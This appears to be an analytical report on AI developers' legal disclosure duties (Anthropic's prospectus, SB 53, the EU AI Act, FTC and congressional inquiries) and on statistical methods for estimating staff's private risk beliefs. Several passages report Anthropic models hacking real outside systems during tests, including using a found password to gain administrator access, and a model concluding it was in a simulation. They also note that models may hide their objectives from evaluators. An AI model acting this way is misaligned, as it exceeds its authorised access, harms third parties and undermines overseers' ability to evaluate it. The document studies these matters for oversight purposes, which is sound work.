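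Because false statements can be penalized, lawyers avoid claims specific enough to be false. "Our models could cause serious harm" is true whether the chance is 1% or 60%. If the chief executive privately believes the chance is 20%, publishing that number would let a future plaintiff compare it with the executive's emails.

Companies list many risks because investors may sue over a risk that was left out, but hardly ever over a listed risk that never materialised. A risk's appearance on the list is therefore weak evidence that it is serious, unless other companies don't list it. Companies can also safely omit some information, because they usually have to disclose only what the law requires and whatever keeps their other statements from misleading people. A company that volunteers one good test result may have to mention the bad ones, so it may prefer to publish none.

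### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its share offering, became public on 26 October. Investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission in such a document without proving that the company meant to mislead them, and deliberate falsehood is a crime. The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews these filings but doesn't vouch for them, and the cover states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The filing's credibility comes mostly from the legal penalties the company could face for false statements.

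The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing run to 69,800 words, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), while Meta's ran to 15,600. But length is a poor measure of danger, since Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, had 50,400 words of risk factors.

The filing's most informative passages describe events that had already happened. Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to include this, because a federal appeals court held in 2021, in a case against Google's parent company, that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already materialised. The filing adds that Anthropic found no evidence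 of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. That is probably true as worded, but it doesn't show how hard Anthropic looked.

The filing is vaguer about extinction. Ortutay quotes its warning that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it operate with great autonomy. That sentence gives no probability, although Amodei has given one in public. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions extinction only briefly and in the passive voice, but Nolan notes that it acknowledges the concern exists even "within our organization". Before the filing, The State of AI had pointed out that Hubinger's post, written under his own name, would contradict the company if it underplayed the danger. Candid statements by employees may therefore limit what a company's lawyers can leave out of a filing.

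The filing is more candid about measurement, warning that Anthropic's ability to tell how well aligned its models are "may decline" as the models get better at concealing their objectives. A company trying only to reassure investors would have left that out.

Anthropic's claims about future capability and compute are easier to miss. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as using AI to improve AI, with the company expecting to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic has promised to spend about $750 billion on computing, according to Mills, and says it underestimated its needs in the past. These commitments are contracts, so they are firmer than a boast about a future cluster, but they don't show how many chips any model used.

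Securities law also covers insincere opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that a company can be liable for stating an opinion it doesn't hold. In the earlier notation, the offence is a difference between S and B. Proving it requires evidence of B, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over emails and minutes that might contain that evidence.

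All this protects shareholders, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. In the passages Ortutay quotes, Anthropic describes a serious safety incident narrowly, as something that "could adversely affect our business".

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the California law that Amodei supported, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek's V3 took. It forbids a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models", or about how the developer manages that risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law exempts statements that were reasonable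 and made in good faith, so it penalizes insincerity and carelessness but not honest error.

Only the state's attorney general can seek a fine, and only from developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The maximum is $1 million per violation. If a lie had a one-in-five chance of being detected, a fine of that size would deter it only if it was worth less than $200,000 to the developer. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter at $16.8 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The company is probably more worried about embarrassment and a court case that opens its files than about the fine.

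The large developers must also publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Outsiders learn almost nothing else about those models, and the public doesn't see the summaries because the law exempts them from public-records requests.

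The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only what they tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training, might not have qualified. The protection doesn't cover what employees told reporters in November, although other laws may. Large developers must also give covered staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

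*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published a few months before SB 53 became law, recommended a "trust but verify" approach that included outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but doesn't require them to use any.

### Compute figures for Brussels

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to record compute figures that they rarely publish. Since August 2025, companies launching general-purpose models in the EU have had to document the number of operations used in training, the time it took and the energy it used. Freely licensed models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate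 the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers for offences that include supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with yearly turnover four times Anthropic's third-quarter figure, the maximum would be about $2 billion, some 2,000 times the Californian fine.

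The Commission's AI Office can demand the compute documentation, but its officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Businesses that build on a model get a shorter document without the compute figures, and the public gets a summary of the training data. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic published nothing on compute, and the Act doesn't require them to. The public benefits only indirectly, because a developer that announces one figure and gives the AI Office another risks officials noticing the discrepancy, though they have no duty to correct the public statement.

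The threshold also gives developers a reason to understate their compute. By DeepSeek's own figures, V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold for the heavier duties. The true figure would have to be three times as high to reach the threshold, and the arithmetic on chip speeds could probably expose an error that large if DeepSeek had reported its chip-hours honestly. The developer of a model that took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could avoid the heavier duties by understating its compute by only about 10%.

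### The FTC investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive claims wherever a company makes them. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, whether or not the company meant to mislead. In 2025, the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency said the detector was only 53% accurate in tests on general text. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

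On 30 September 2026 a spokesperson confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies but declined to say more, according to AP's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the agency opened the investigation in the summer. The news came a day after technology leaders signed an accord on self-regulation at the White House, according to Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026). Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026) reports that the FTC had issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic by 15 October.

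Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) summarises reports that the agency is looking into unfair or deceptive acts, but none of the reports identified the conduct in question. Developers will probably be slower to call a model safe if the FTC objects to reassurances that the summer's incidents contradicted, or slower to call one dangerous if it objects to frightening claims. Until the FTC specifies the conduct, the cautious response is to say less about both the safety and the dangers of models.

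The agency also planned to ask METR for information. Developers may show METR less of their confidential material if they expect its notes to reach a regulator.

### Casar's questions to Anthropic

On 10 August 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led a letter to Amodei about three incidents in which, it said, Anthropic's models had hacked "unsuspecting companies" without Anthropic's knowledge (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The Next Web reports that 22 members of Congress signed it. Anthropic replied on 24 August, and on 2 September Casar (2026) wrote back that the response was insufficient.

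| Subject | What Anthropic answered, by Casar's account | What he says it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The earliest incident was in April. The company began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July. | Whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before then |
| Other incidents | It had reviewed 141,006 test runs. | Which models and dates these covered, whether the three incidents were the only ones, and how often models in internal use had acted outside their permitted environment |
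| The model's reasoning | Mythos 5 recognised that its action would be an attack if the environment were real, then concluded that it was in a simulation. | The prompts, the reasoning records and the results of follow-up experiments |
| Safeguards | Those on its released products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". | The logs that outsiders would need to test this |

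Anthropic's answers concern events it had already examined, and the claim about safeguards covers only "these three incidents". Most of the unanswered questions were requests for assurances about everything else, or for commitments. For example, Casar asked whether Anthropic would delay training runs until METR had finished a review.

A company with nothing to hide might have answered the same way. A false answer could have caused legal trouble under SB 53 or securities law, but the signatories had no subpoena and couldn't punish Anthropic for skipping a question. Even a hearing would have required the agreement of the Republican Speaker of the House. Caution also turned out to be wise, because in October Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government websites. An assurance in August that there had been only three incidents would probably have been wrong.

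Anthropic said it was still investigating. On 31 August it had publicly committed to further work on the incidents and to METR's independent review. It may also have had good reasons to withhold the logs, which could contain the victims' data or instructions for repeating the attacks.

Casar's judgment that Anthropic's response was insufficient is weak evidence of evasion by itself, since he told OpenAI the same thing (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). His comparison between the companies is stronger evidence. OpenAI had published a full technical report on 26 August and had put its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards, so Anthropic could presumably have said more. Casar asked for full answers by 15 September.

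### When officials choose whom to punish

A government that can punish false statements can also investigate true ones it dislikes. Anthropic has warned investors about this risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the prospectus lists investigations, selective application of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas as possible results of the company's public positions. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes the phrase "disproportionately or selectively targeted". The prospectus doesn't name Trump, and the company says it expects to keep speaking out. Lawyers list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the passage alone would be weak evidence of a real threat, but the government had already blacklisted the company in February and restricted its models in June.

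The same law can encourage honesty or lying, depending on how officials enforce it, as an example with invented numbers shows. A developer has a dangerous model and would gain 10 by calling it safe. The fine for a misleading statement is 50. Under even-handed enforcement, officials fine 30% of false claims of safety and no true warnings. Under selective enforcement, officials who dislike alarming statements fine only 5% of false claims of safety, and they fine 20% of true warnings as misleading.

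| | Calls it safe (false) | Calls it dangerous (true) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed enforcement | 10 − 15 = −5 | 0 | Truth |
| Selective enforcement | 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 | −10 | Lie |
| Selective, but courts overturn nine in ten fines for true warnings | 7.5 | −1 − 3 in legal costs = −4 | Lie |
| Selective, plus a second, even-handed regulator | 7.5 − 15 = −7.5 | −10 | Lie |
| Selective, with both courts and a second regulator | −7.5 | −4 | Truth |

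Courts protect people who tell the truth but can't make officials pursue liars. A second regulator pursues liars, but the first can still punish warnings. In this example the developer tells the truth only when there are both courts and a second regulator. Doubling the fine under selective enforcement would increase the advantage of lying from 17.5 to 25.

Courts have restrained American officials in some cases. In a preliminary ruling in August 2025, a federal judge blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, because it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. But final rulings take time. Anthropic began losing contracts in February 2026. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but she didn't issue her full ruling until August, and another court ruled against the company a month later. Investigations can also be costly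 even when no case follows.

Fixed reporting duties give officials less choice over whom to question and when. If every developer above a set size has to answer the same questions every three months, reporting a bad result is routine and looks less like a provocation. A missing answer is also informative, because everyone knows the developer was required to give one. But a standard form can't include questions about a danger nobody foresaw, and lawyers will fill it with the same vague language they use in a prospectus.

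The FTC is less independent than it was designed to be. It has seats for members of both parties, but Trump dismissed its two Democrats in March 2025. That December, the FTC withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing Trump's AI policy. California's attorney general, the European Commission and private shareholders don't answer to the White House. They have their own biases, but they are unlikely to all want the same falsehood. Trump has tried to weaken state enforcement with a December 2025 order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

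Legislators could also limit the penalties to statements of checkable fact, such as operations used, test scores and the dates of incidents. Officials would then find it harder to prosecute a chief executive for a forecast they disliked. But the law would no longer cover insincere forecasts, and a developer's estimate of the danger is the statement outsiders find hardest to check by other means.

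## Combining the evidence to correct a public statement

No document that a developer files under penalty for false statements records what its insiders privately think about the danger, and no survey, archive or leak reveals it exactly. Outsiders can still estimate it by combining several imperfect sources, much as a school estimates a pupil's ability from her marks in different exams. Statisticians call a quantity that can't be observed directly a latent variable.

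### Several biased readings of one belief

Let B be the percentage of a developer's staff who privately think the risk of catastrophe is high. Each source gives a reading

X = a + kB + e

X might be the percentage who say so in public, or how often staff mention catastrophe in their posts. Here a is the source's constant bias, k is how far its reading moves when B rises by one point, and e is noise that averages out over many readings.

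Adding more sources doesn't solve the problem by itself, because all the readings would be the same if B were 10 points higher and every source's a were 10k lower. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) proved a similar result in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* for yes-or-no answers from language models whose errors may depend on each other. Even assuming the answers lean in the right direction, the true share could be anything from 0 to 100% until someone calibrates the answers against outside information.

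At least one source therefore needs a known a and k, so pressure must not affect it. For compute, that source could be electricity use. For risk, the best candidate is a protected survey, assuming its bias is zero. If 20% of staff call the risk high in public and 45% call it high in a protected survey, the bias of the public figure is −25 points. Calibrating a word count would require at least two protected surveys with different results, because both its a and its k are unknown.

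Once two sources are calibrated, an outsider can average them, giving more weight to the more precise one. Suppose the protected survey gives 45%, with a margin of error of 12 points, and a separate survey of former employees gives 37%, with a margin of 18. The usual method weights each figure by one over its squared margin, which gives 43%, with a margin of 10. But if people left because they were worried, the former employees' answers have their own bias, and including them could make the estimate worse.

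A constant bias is also a crude picture of pressure. Shamaileh, in *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates*, instead models what a person says as a compromise:

stated answer = w × rewarded answer + (1 − w) × private view

The weight w grows with the penalty for deviating from the rewarded answer and shrinks the more a person dislikes misstating her view. Suppose an executive publicly puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the rewarded answer is zero, and w is between 0 and 0.6. Her private figure is then between 10% and 25%. If her audience instead rewards alarm, her private figure is below 10%. A staff survey can help estimate w for her only if she responds to pressure much as her staff do.

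Silence is also hard to interpret in Shamaileh's model. On a scale from 1 (critical) to 5 (loyal), with "don't know" at 3, a critic whose private view is 1 will say 2 when w is 0.25, "don't know" when it is 0.5, and 4 when it is 0.75. As pressure grows, the number of people who skip a question therefore rises and then falls. Shamaileh simulated 2,000 countries with identical private opinions and found that measures like Shen and Truex's index did not reliably indicate falsification. An outsider who saw AI staff skipping fewer questions about danger couldn't tell whether they felt freer or more frightened.

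The correction fails completely as w approaches 1, because then everybody gives the rewarded answer. *Estimating True Beliefs in Opinion Dynamics with Social Pressure* (2023) notes that public opinions can become almost uniform over time when people adjust what they say to what they hear. *Inference in Opinion Dynamics under Social Pressure* (2021) models a person as more likely to state her real opinion the more often she has heard others express it. The bias then depends on who spoke earlier, so it is unlikely to stay constant.

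### Joining a direct question to a list

Since list experiments are imprecise, it helps to use them only where they are needed. Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2013), in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, ask everybody both ways. They believe the people who admit to the sensitive view, and use the list to estimate how many of the others are hiding it:

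share = share who admit it + share who don't × list estimate among those who don't

Suppose 300 of 1,000 employees tell an interviewer that the risk is high, and the list estimate for the other 700 is 20%. The combined estimate is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 44%. Its margin of error is about 11 points, compared with 12 for the list alone. If 600 employees had said so, the margin would have been about 8 points.

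Aronow and his co-authors tried this on 1,014 paid online volunteers. Of the roughly half who answered the direct questions first, two-thirds openly favoured nuclear power, and the standard error of the estimate fell from 8.4 to 4.9 points. Only 11% openly agreed that Muslims should not teach in public schools. The combined estimate for that view was 19%, and its standard error fell only from 8.1 to 7.4 points. Pollsters most need help when few people will admit a view, but the method helps least in those cases.

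People's open answers provide a useful check on the list. Those who openly hold a view should report one more item, on average, when the list includes it. Among people who openly said they watched CNN, the increase was only 0.70, and on a question about public transport it was 0.79. Neither subject is sensitive, so this looks like the undercounting that Frye and colleagues found in Russia. If openly worried AI employees raised the average count by only 0.8, a pollster could suspect that the list was also missing about a fifth of the employees who were worried but didn't say so.

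Asking the list questions first caused a different problem. People who had seen CNN on their list were 13 points more likely to later say they watched it, and the effect appeared again in a replication. Aronow and colleagues recommend putting the questions in random order.

They also assume that nobody falsely claims the sensitive view, and warn that this assumption can fail when different groups feel pressure in opposite directions. At an AI developer, a safety researcher might exaggerate her worry to fit in with her team while a salesman hides his. They don't recommend the method where an admission could endanger the person making it, and give the example of an Afghan villager who supports NATO. An engineer who might lose her job or visa is in less danger, but a careful pollster might still leave out the direct question.

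### Ranges for an unknown bias

When the size of a bias is unknown, the correction should be given as a range. Economists call this partial identification, and the width of the range depends on the assumptions made.

Non-response is the simplest case. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 employees answer a protected survey and 45% of them call the risk high. If none of the other 400 agree, the true share is 27%, and if all of them do, it is 67%. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) points out that such ranges need no assumptions about the missing people but are often too wide to be useful. It narrows them by separating the kinds of non-response. If 300 of the 400 were on leave and probably resemble those who answered, and the other 100 refused, the range becomes 41% to 51%.

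In 1995, Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski showed how to calculate a range for the true figure when some answers are false. The method requires only an upper limit on the share of false answers, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains. For example, if 20% of staff publicly call the risk high and at most 30% of staff misstate their view, then between 0% and 50% of staff actually think the risk is high.

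| Further assumption | Private share who call the risk high |
|---|---|
| None | 0–50% |
| Nobody pretends to be worried | 20–50% |
| Misstatement has nothing to do with what people believe | 0–29% |

The appendix to *Skip sequencing* (2008) explains the difference between the first and last rows. The last row suits random errors, such as misread questions. Using it here would be a serious mistake, because it is worried people who misstate their views under pressure. The last row excludes the protected survey's 45%.

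*Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) suggests taking the ceiling from earlier studies or administrative records, and notes that a lower ceiling gives a tighter range. Blair and colleagues' surveys of support for authoritarian regimes would suggest a ceiling of about 24 points, but roughly a quarter of such cases probably exceed it.

Comparing teams can also narrow the range for the share of staff who are privately worried. Suppose half the safety team publicly call the risk high. If nobody pretends to be worried, at least half of the worried people on that team speak up. If worried people on other teams speak up at the same rate, the 20% of all staff who speak publicly are at least half of the worried, so at most 40% of staff are worried. *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (2020) derives the general formula. Combining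 this limit with a protected survey's range of 33–57% would leave 33–40%. But safety researchers probably speak more freely than other staff, since identifying risks is their job, and in that case the 40% limit is too low.

### A spring and an autumn

Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees. In spring, 20% of them say publicly that the risk is high, while 45% (give or take 12 points) say so in a protected survey. By autumn, only 10% say so publicly.

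It is tempting to reuse the spring correction. Adding the 25-point gap to the autumn figure gives 35%, so private worry seems to have fallen by 10 points. But the 25 cancels out when one subtracts the two estimates:

(10 + 25) − (20 + 25) = −10

The calculation assumes that pressure stayed constant, but the outsider was trying to find out whether it had. The corrected figure will therefore fall by exactly as much as the public one, whatever the cause. If the government had frightened the staff over the summer and their private worry had stayed at 45%, the gap would have grown to 35 points, and the old correction would have wrongly suggested that they were less worried.

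Even that assumption allows more than one answer. If "constant pressure" means that the same proportion of worried people speak up, the outsider should multiply by 45/20 instead of adding 25, and the autumn estimate is 22.5%. The spring data can't show which version is right. Jiang and Yang concluded from the purge in Shanghai that falsification is better understood as a variable than as a constant, which is evidence against both versions.

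The table shows what an outsider would see under four explanations, ignoring sampling error. The neutral question is whether scientific journals should pay their reviewers, and 40% of staff publicly supported paying them in spring.

| What changed over the summer | Autumn protected survey | Public share among staff present both times | Autumn public share on the neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|
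| Pressure to play down danger grew | 45% | 20% → 10% | 40% |
| People became less worried | 35% | 20% → 10% | 40% |
| Half the outspoken staff left | 40% | 11% → 11% | 40% |
| Staff became quieter about everything | 45% | 20% → 10% | 20% |

A second protected survey is the only one of these checks that can distinguish a change in employees' beliefs from the effect of pressure on what they say, but with the same sample size it would do so imprecisely. Each survey has a margin of error of 12 percentage points, so the difference between them has a margin of 17. If the autumn survey found that 38% were worried, private worry could have fallen by as much as 24 points or risen by as much as 10. The outsider could be fairly confident that many more employees were worried in autumn than the 10% who said so, but not that private worry had changed.

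To measure a 10-point change, each survey would need a margin of error of about 7 points, which takes roughly 3,100 answers to a single list. An anonymous direct question to 400 people would measure the same change for less money, provided they trusted the promise of anonymity.

Departures matter because the opinions employees express can change overall without anybody changing her mind. In the third row, 100 of the 200 outspoken employees leave, and the company replaces them with people who are as worried as the staff were in spring but say nothing. The public share halves, although every remaining employee says what she said before. Following the same people over time reveals that turnover caused the drop. Why people left is a separate question, since they may have feared the technology, been pushed out by the company, or moved to a rival that pays more.

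The neutral question detects a general silence, such as one that lawyers impose before a share offering. It can't distinguish belief from pressure when both affect only what people say about danger. Few opinions about AI are also neutral enough to use for this question.

Two staff letters from 2026 show how easily an unplanned comparison can mislead. The February letter backed Anthropic's limits on military AI. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, it had over 450 verified signatures from Google and OpenAI, and about half the signers were anonymous. The July letter asked the government for tools to slow AI down. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of that letter's list of signatories, has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones, so only 24% were anonymous.

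The letters don't show that staff became braver between February and July. The February letter called on the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demands while the Pentagon was negotiating with both companies, so anyone who signed was publicly pressing their own employer. In July, the largest group of signers, 533 people, worked for Anthropic, whose chief executive had also signed, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's staff risked little by agreeing with him in public. Neither letter includes information about people who considered signing and decided not to.

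The organisers of the February letter evidently understood thresholds. The letter said the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

The July list also bears on whether the September posts were a cascade. Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and OpenAI's Jason Wolfe had all signed it under their own names six weeks earlier, so although they went much further in September, they had not been entirely hiding their concern.

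### Which evidence suits which subject

| Subject | Best source that pressure can hardly reach | If the developer overstates | If the developer understates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tests that outsiders run, proofs that a computer checks | A rerun usually exposes it | Hard to detect, especially for unreleased models |
| Compute | Electricity, cooling, published parameters | Visible when the claimed site is large | Easy to hide in rented or scattered chips |
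| Risk | None for the danger itself; protected surveys for what staff believe | Protected surveys, since calm staff seldom call reporters | Protected surveys, leaks, reviewers with confidential access |

When sources disagree about compute, a physical measurement should usually outweigh what people say, as satellite estimates did for Musk's data centre. When they disagree about capability, one documented success outweighs any number of failures or denials. No such rule exists for risk, so the best an outsider can do is give a range that includes every estimate she has no good reason to reject.

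Some apparent disagreements are answers to different questions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, while Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. He was talking mostly about systems that don't exist yet, so both could be right, and averaging their judgments wouldn't give a useful estimate of either risk.

Surveys of AI researchers have the same problem. In one large survey, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers to see whether public debate represented their opinions. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes from the same survey that researchers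 mostly aren't concerned about that threat. People who don't mention extinction when asked an open question may still give it a 10% chance when asked for a number. A change of wording between spring and autumn could easily produce a 10-point difference.

Even a perfect measurement of what staff believe would leave the danger uncertain, because staff can misjudge it, and anonymity doesn't make their estimates more accurate. In discussing Anthropic's use of a survey of its own staff, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cited the company's framing of the questions and METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.

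### A monitoring scheme fixed in advance

A monitoring body should publish its questions, word lists, dates and calculations before it collects any data, so that it can't choose its comparisons to fit the results.

Parts of such a scheme already exist. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers repeatedly, and found that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Ranks are a poor measure of change because a company can fall when its rivals improve. A monitor should therefore publish the underlying scores as well. For its pilot study of four developers, METR fixed an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March. It also stated whether redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions, which readers of any monitoring report would want to know.

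AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, is also running a protected survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey collects no IP addresses and makes every question optional, including the name of the employer. To keep out impostors, it asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer. Because people choose whether to take part, the survey can show what kinds of concern exist and what stops people from raising them, but not what share of the staff are concerned.

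In a fuller scheme, an outside body could draw 130 employees at random every month and ask them the same anonymous questions, including several neutral ones. The margin of error would be about 9 points for one month's results and 5 points for a quarter's, which is small enough to detect a 10-point change from one quarter to the next. The body would also save a daily copy of each developer's policies, model documentation and public staff posts, and keep a list of senior staff who leave.

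An extra survey would follow within two weeks of specified events, which might include a government order against a developer, the resignation of a safety leader, or a halt in training. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents. An extra survey that month would have been valuable, but only if there were regular surveys from before the incidents to compare it with.

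The number of leaks could also be tracked over time. AIWI counted sixteen cases in twelve months in which insiders took safety concerns to journalists anonymously. That number could rise because insiders are more concerned or more courageous, or because more journalists are interested, so a rise should prompt a survey before anyone draws a conclusion.

The body also needs a rule to limit false alarms. If it checks ten series every quarter and each has a one-in-twenty chance of showing a change when nothing has happened, it will raise about two false alarms a year. It could wait to announce that pressure has increased until two different kinds of evidence, such as the survey and the text archive, both show an increase.

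### Objections to the scheme

Individual views are hard to keep private in small groups. Suppose the monitor reports that 18 of the 40 people on a safety team are worried. One person leaves, and the monitor next reports 17 of 39. If nobody else has changed their mind, the manager now knows that the person who left was worried. Reporting only a range, such as "between 40% and 50%", would prevent this, but it would also hide many real changes. For a team of five, the monitor should probably publish nothing.

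Promises of anonymity can also be less clear than they look. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on its survey page, but also says that it will "monitor metadata on survey completion" to catch fake respondents. AIWI may mean two different kinds of metadata, but an engineer who is afraid of her employer may not assume so.

Developers can coach their staff without telling anyone to lie. A manager might explain that "high risk" should mean a better-than-even chance this year, or remind people that the results will affect the share price. Such coaching changes both the protected and the public answers, so the gap between them shrinks and pressure seems to have eased. Defining terms clearly in the question makes coaching harder.

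A developer could also discourage staff from answering or refuse to supply a staff list. If the number who answer falls from 600 to 300 out of 1,000, the worst-case range widens from 40 points to 70. The monitor should publish response rates for each company, since a refusal is informative when rivals have agreed to the same terms. But a company might refuse because it doubts the monitor can protect company secrets.

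Employees may have their own reasons to mislead. Protection removes the penalty for admitting worry, but also any penalty for exaggerating it. Someone who wants stricter regulation and knows that senators will read the results could call the risk high without quite believing it. The protected figure would then be too high, and using it to correct public statements would carry the error into every one of them.

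More sources also don't necessarily mean more information. Five independent estimates, each with a margin of error of 12 points, have a combined margin of about 5. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because employees, reporters and reviewers all heard about the same test, the combined margin is about 9. Adding more sources with the same correlation could not bring it below about 8.5. The monitor usually can't measure that correlation without a source it already trusts.

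Finally, a government or a developer can put pressure on the monitor. The American testing centre stopped publishing, and the Federal Trade Commission planned to ask METR for information. If a monitor keeps no names, it can't be made to hand them over. Splitting the work between bodies in different countries would make the monitoring harder to suppress, and if they have all promised to publish on a fixed date, people will notice when a report is missing. A fixed date doesn't protect against softer pressure, such as from a funder who would prefer a calmer summary, but publishing the raw totals would let readers summarize the results themselves.
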